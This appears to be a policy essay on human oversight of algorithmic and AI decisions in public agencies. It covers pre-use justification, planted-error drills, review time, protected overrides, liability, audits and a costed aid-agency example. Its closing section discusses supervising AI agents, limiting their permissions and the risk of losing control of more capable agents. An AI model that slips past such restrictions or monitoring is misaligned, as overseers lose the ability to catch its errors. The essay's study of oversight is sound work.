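Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it, in a written report on whether it suits the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, open tests. An algorithm that performed well could make decisions that need little discretion mostly on its own. When the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs much discretion, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people would also decide, but they would use the algorithm only if research showed that it helped them.

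The report would also need evidence that the planned oversight works. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who will use the system, followed by continued monitoring. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public report, a public meeting and approval by the council.

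*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such experiments with the alternative, a checklist. A checklist can confirm that a consular officer has attended a course and has a stop button. In an experiment, testers would give her files with known errors and count how many she catches. The experiment reveals much more, but it requires people who know how to run such studies.

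Gaube and colleagues offer a template that an agency could use for its report. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. For each system, the agency writes down who watches it, what signals they receive and what they are allowed to do, at three levels: single outputs, patterns over time, and compliance with laws and contracts. When they tried the template on paper for a hiring system, they noticed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. A paper exercise cannot show that the template leads to better decisions.

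Green's proposal requires the use of a machine to be justified but leaves existing human decisions largely unexamined. A ministry with biased visa officers could keep them in charge for years while it prepared a report on a fairer tool. Testing the officers and the tool on the same files would be more even-handed. Public approval is also harder to arrange across borders. A city council represents most of the people its police watch, but a food agency's board represents governments, so Somali families would have no say unless the board also consulted them.

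### Planting mistakes for reviewers to find

Airports have tested human reviewers during their normal work for years. Real weapons are rare in luggage, and people miss rare things more often than common ones. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contained one than when 50 percent did. Many airports therefore use software that adds stored images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and shows screeners whether they caught them. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they catch too few.

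*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the planted threat images. This figure may overstate how well they detect real threats, because some of the images looked fake, and a screener who learns to spot bad editing could score well and still miss a bomb. Screeners rated a sample of 600 images, and the results suggest that about 34 percent of planted images had a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

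Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar test for people who use AI. The organisation secretly puts a mistake into the AI's advice and sees whether the user rejects it. Afterwards it corrects any harm, explains the exercise and trains those who failed. Hunter and colleagues do not report a trial. They warn that drills could make staff anxious, push them towards AI tools that nobody monitors, or teach them to distrust good advice. They think a live drill would always be too dangerous in nuclear command, so drills there would need a separate training environment.

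An agency could reduce the risk of reviewers becoming too distrustful by also planting correct outputs that look odd and counting how many each reviewer overturns. However, it would need many cases to score an individual reliably. If a reviewer catches seven of ten planted errors, a 95 percent confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 35 to 93 percent, which is a poor basis for dismissing her. The combined results of all reviewers could still show whether the office as a whole has a problem.

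### Enough time and an independent first judgement

Limiting how many cases each reviewer handles is the most direct protection against nominal approval. Faas and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

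More time does not guarantee a better check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. A limit also achieves nothing if the agency lets every case above it go through unread, so managers must decide in advance whether those cases will wait or go to someone else.

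An agency can also hide the machine's output until the reviewer has recorded her own judgement. Green cites experiments in which this step improved decisions. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, also suggests that order matters. AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they saw the summaries first, and often did not change the minds of people who had already read the reviews.

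The drawback is that people may stick to a wrong first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 trials in which 27 participants initially disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer, even after the researchers allowed for whether that answer was correct. The analysis was small and exploratory, but it suggests that a first judgement protects independence better than it protects accuracy. A first judgement can still be useful for an aid budget, because disagreement between the official and the software identifies the cases that deserve discussion, but an officer facing an incoming missile has no time for that discussion.

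### Freedom to refuse and a record of the results

Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change someone's group, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, staff were supposed to check the debt notices that the Robodebt system produced for welfare recipients. Management cared more about the number of notices than their accuracy, and many staff processed them without a proper review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that, in organisations that measure output, overriding a system should never harm a reviewer's career.

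To protect staff who override a system's recommendation, an agency could leave disputed cases out of its productivity targets. It could also ask for written reasons for a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as for overrides. Green mentions schemes that require a written reason and a supervisor's approval only for overrides, which makes agreement the easier choice. But these protections would help a judge who overrules a score out of prejudice as much as an adviser who has noticed a mistake, so the agency should check whether overrides fall more heavily on one group.

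Published records can show outsiders whether any of this works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control but weaken that control. It recommends tracking the quality of overrides, how often staff refer cases upwards, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. An override rate alone does not show whether the overrides were right, so an agency should publish how many wrong outputs its reviewers corrected and how many correct ones they wrongly changed.

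To do so, it has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases. The EDPS warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and can miss errors that affect a small group. It recommends checking risky and uncertain cases more often. Publishing override rates can also distort behaviour. If managers come to regard a 5 percent override rate as healthy, staff may reject sound outputs to reach it.

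### Liability, purchasing and inspection

Liability makes the institution that chose a system pay for its mistakes. After welfare recipients challenged Robodebt in court, the Australian government announced in 2020 that it would repay A$721 million. Hunter and colleagues expect insurers to offer lower premiums to organisations with good risk management, which would reward those that test their reviewers before an accident. But compensation can come years late, and when a government pays, the money comes from taxpayers, not the officials who set the targets. A UN agency would also have to waive its immunity or agree in advance to another way of settling claims.

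Purchasing conditions can prevent some problems before the software arrives. A food agency could refuse to buy a system unless it accepts planted test cases, shows the options it excluded and records what each reviewer saw. The contract could also let the agency publish error rates. Buyers should also test how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, however, one system needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. At 20 minutes per case, that difference would add 32 hours of review for every 1,000 cases.

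Securing these conditions depends on the buyer's bargaining power. A small agency may have to accept the supplier's standard contract, and a supplier may refuse to reveal trade secrets.

Outside inspectors can examine what an agency would rather not publish. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That figure alone proves little, but it is a reason for inspectors to look further. Inspectors may become too close to the people they inspect. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, would limit or rotate their terms, involve several people in oversight decisions and let people affected by a system go to court. Inspection is even harder between rival armies.

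### What it would cost to choose 200 districts

Suppose a food agency works in 12 countries. Every three months, software recommends which 200 of 600 districts should share $100 million of emergency food, an average of $500,000 each. If staff spend five minutes approving or rejecting the recommendation for each of the 600 districts, they need 50 hours. The hours in the next table are invented to illustrate how long the agency might need if it replaced quick approval with all eight arrangements.

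| Arrangement | Evidence that it helps | Work every three months | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on cases | Indirect, from studies of hurried reviewers | 45 minutes for each of 600 districts | 450 |
| Judgement before the output | Experiments, some of them small | 15 more minutes for each district | 150 |
| Planted test cases | Long use at airports | 30 cases at an hour each, plus 30 hours to prepare and discuss them | 60 |
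| Protected refusal | Cases in which its absence did harm | Written reasons in 60 cases, half an hour each | 30 |
| Override and error records | Little direct evidence | Surveys of 40 districts at 8 hours each, plus 20 hours to publish | 340 |
| Institutional liability | Repayments after Robodebt | 100 complaints at an hour each | 100 |
| Purchasing conditions | A comparison of two systems | Testing and negotiation | 30 |
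| Outside inspection | The VioGén audit | A quarter of a yearly inspection | 40 |

The total is 1,200 hours. If one person works about 400 hours in three months, the agency needs three full-time staff, whereas quick approval takes an eighth of one person's time. At $50 an hour, the extra 1,150 hours cost $57,500. This is less than 0.06 percent of the food budget, but it would feed about 3,800 people for a month if a month's ration costs $15.

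Delay could do more harm than the expense. Three reviewers, each reading files for 30 hours a week, would need seven weeks to review the 600 districts and 30 test cases, compared with about half a week for quick approval. People could die during those seven weeks, and the data would be out of date by the end. The agency could finish in one week with 21 reviewers, but it would have to find and train them.

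A less time-consuming plan is to act at once on the clear cases and give a full review to only 150 districts. These would be the 120 with scores closest to the cut-off or with the poorest data, and 30 chosen at random from the other 480. The reading, including the test cases, would take two weeks, and the total would fall to 750 hours. But if the software was wrong about 5 percent of the 480 clear cases, or 24 districts, the random sample would on average include only one or two of them. The agency would depend on field staff and complaints to find the others, so it would need someone with the authority to reopen a decision.

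Either plan could easily repay its cost. If reviewers moved $500,000 of food from a district that did not need it to one that did, the gain would be several times the extra expense, provided they did not overturn an equally good decision elsewhere.

Green's test before use would need its own budget. If 20 staff each judged 30 past cases with the software and 30 without it, at an hour per case, the experiment would take another 1,200 hours. The agency could also score the software's recommendations on those cases. If the software alone did better than staff using it, the board could drop routine review and use the staff for appeals and field reports, but the board would still have to choose whom to help first.

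### Systems that reviewers cannot follow

A reviewer can check a district's ranking against field reports, but may be unable to check the work of an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little instruction. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the agent will complete a ten-step task without a mistake about 90 percent of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37 percent. If it misreads a price at step 12, the finished report may not show the error.

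*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents are working. Reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and thoroughly testing their behaviour over many steps is too expensive for most organisations. Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 86 systems and found that 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Frequent stops give people a chance to notice mistakes, but they also reduce the speed that organisations buy agents for.

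Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before use. An aid agency could keep its staff able to oversee any such system by having them assess some districts without software every season, which would add to the hours in the table.

The agency could also let an agent collect prices and draft the list of districts but give it no access to the payment system. This would prevent the agent from sending money by mistake, even if no reviewer was watching. It would not stop an official from approving a false but convincing draft, and it would work only while the agent stayed within its permissions. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that stopping one incident gives no assurance that people can keep control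 of more capable agents. The agency would therefore have to test the agent's restrictions again each time it adopted a more capable one, and be willing to go back to the older agent if the restrictions failed.
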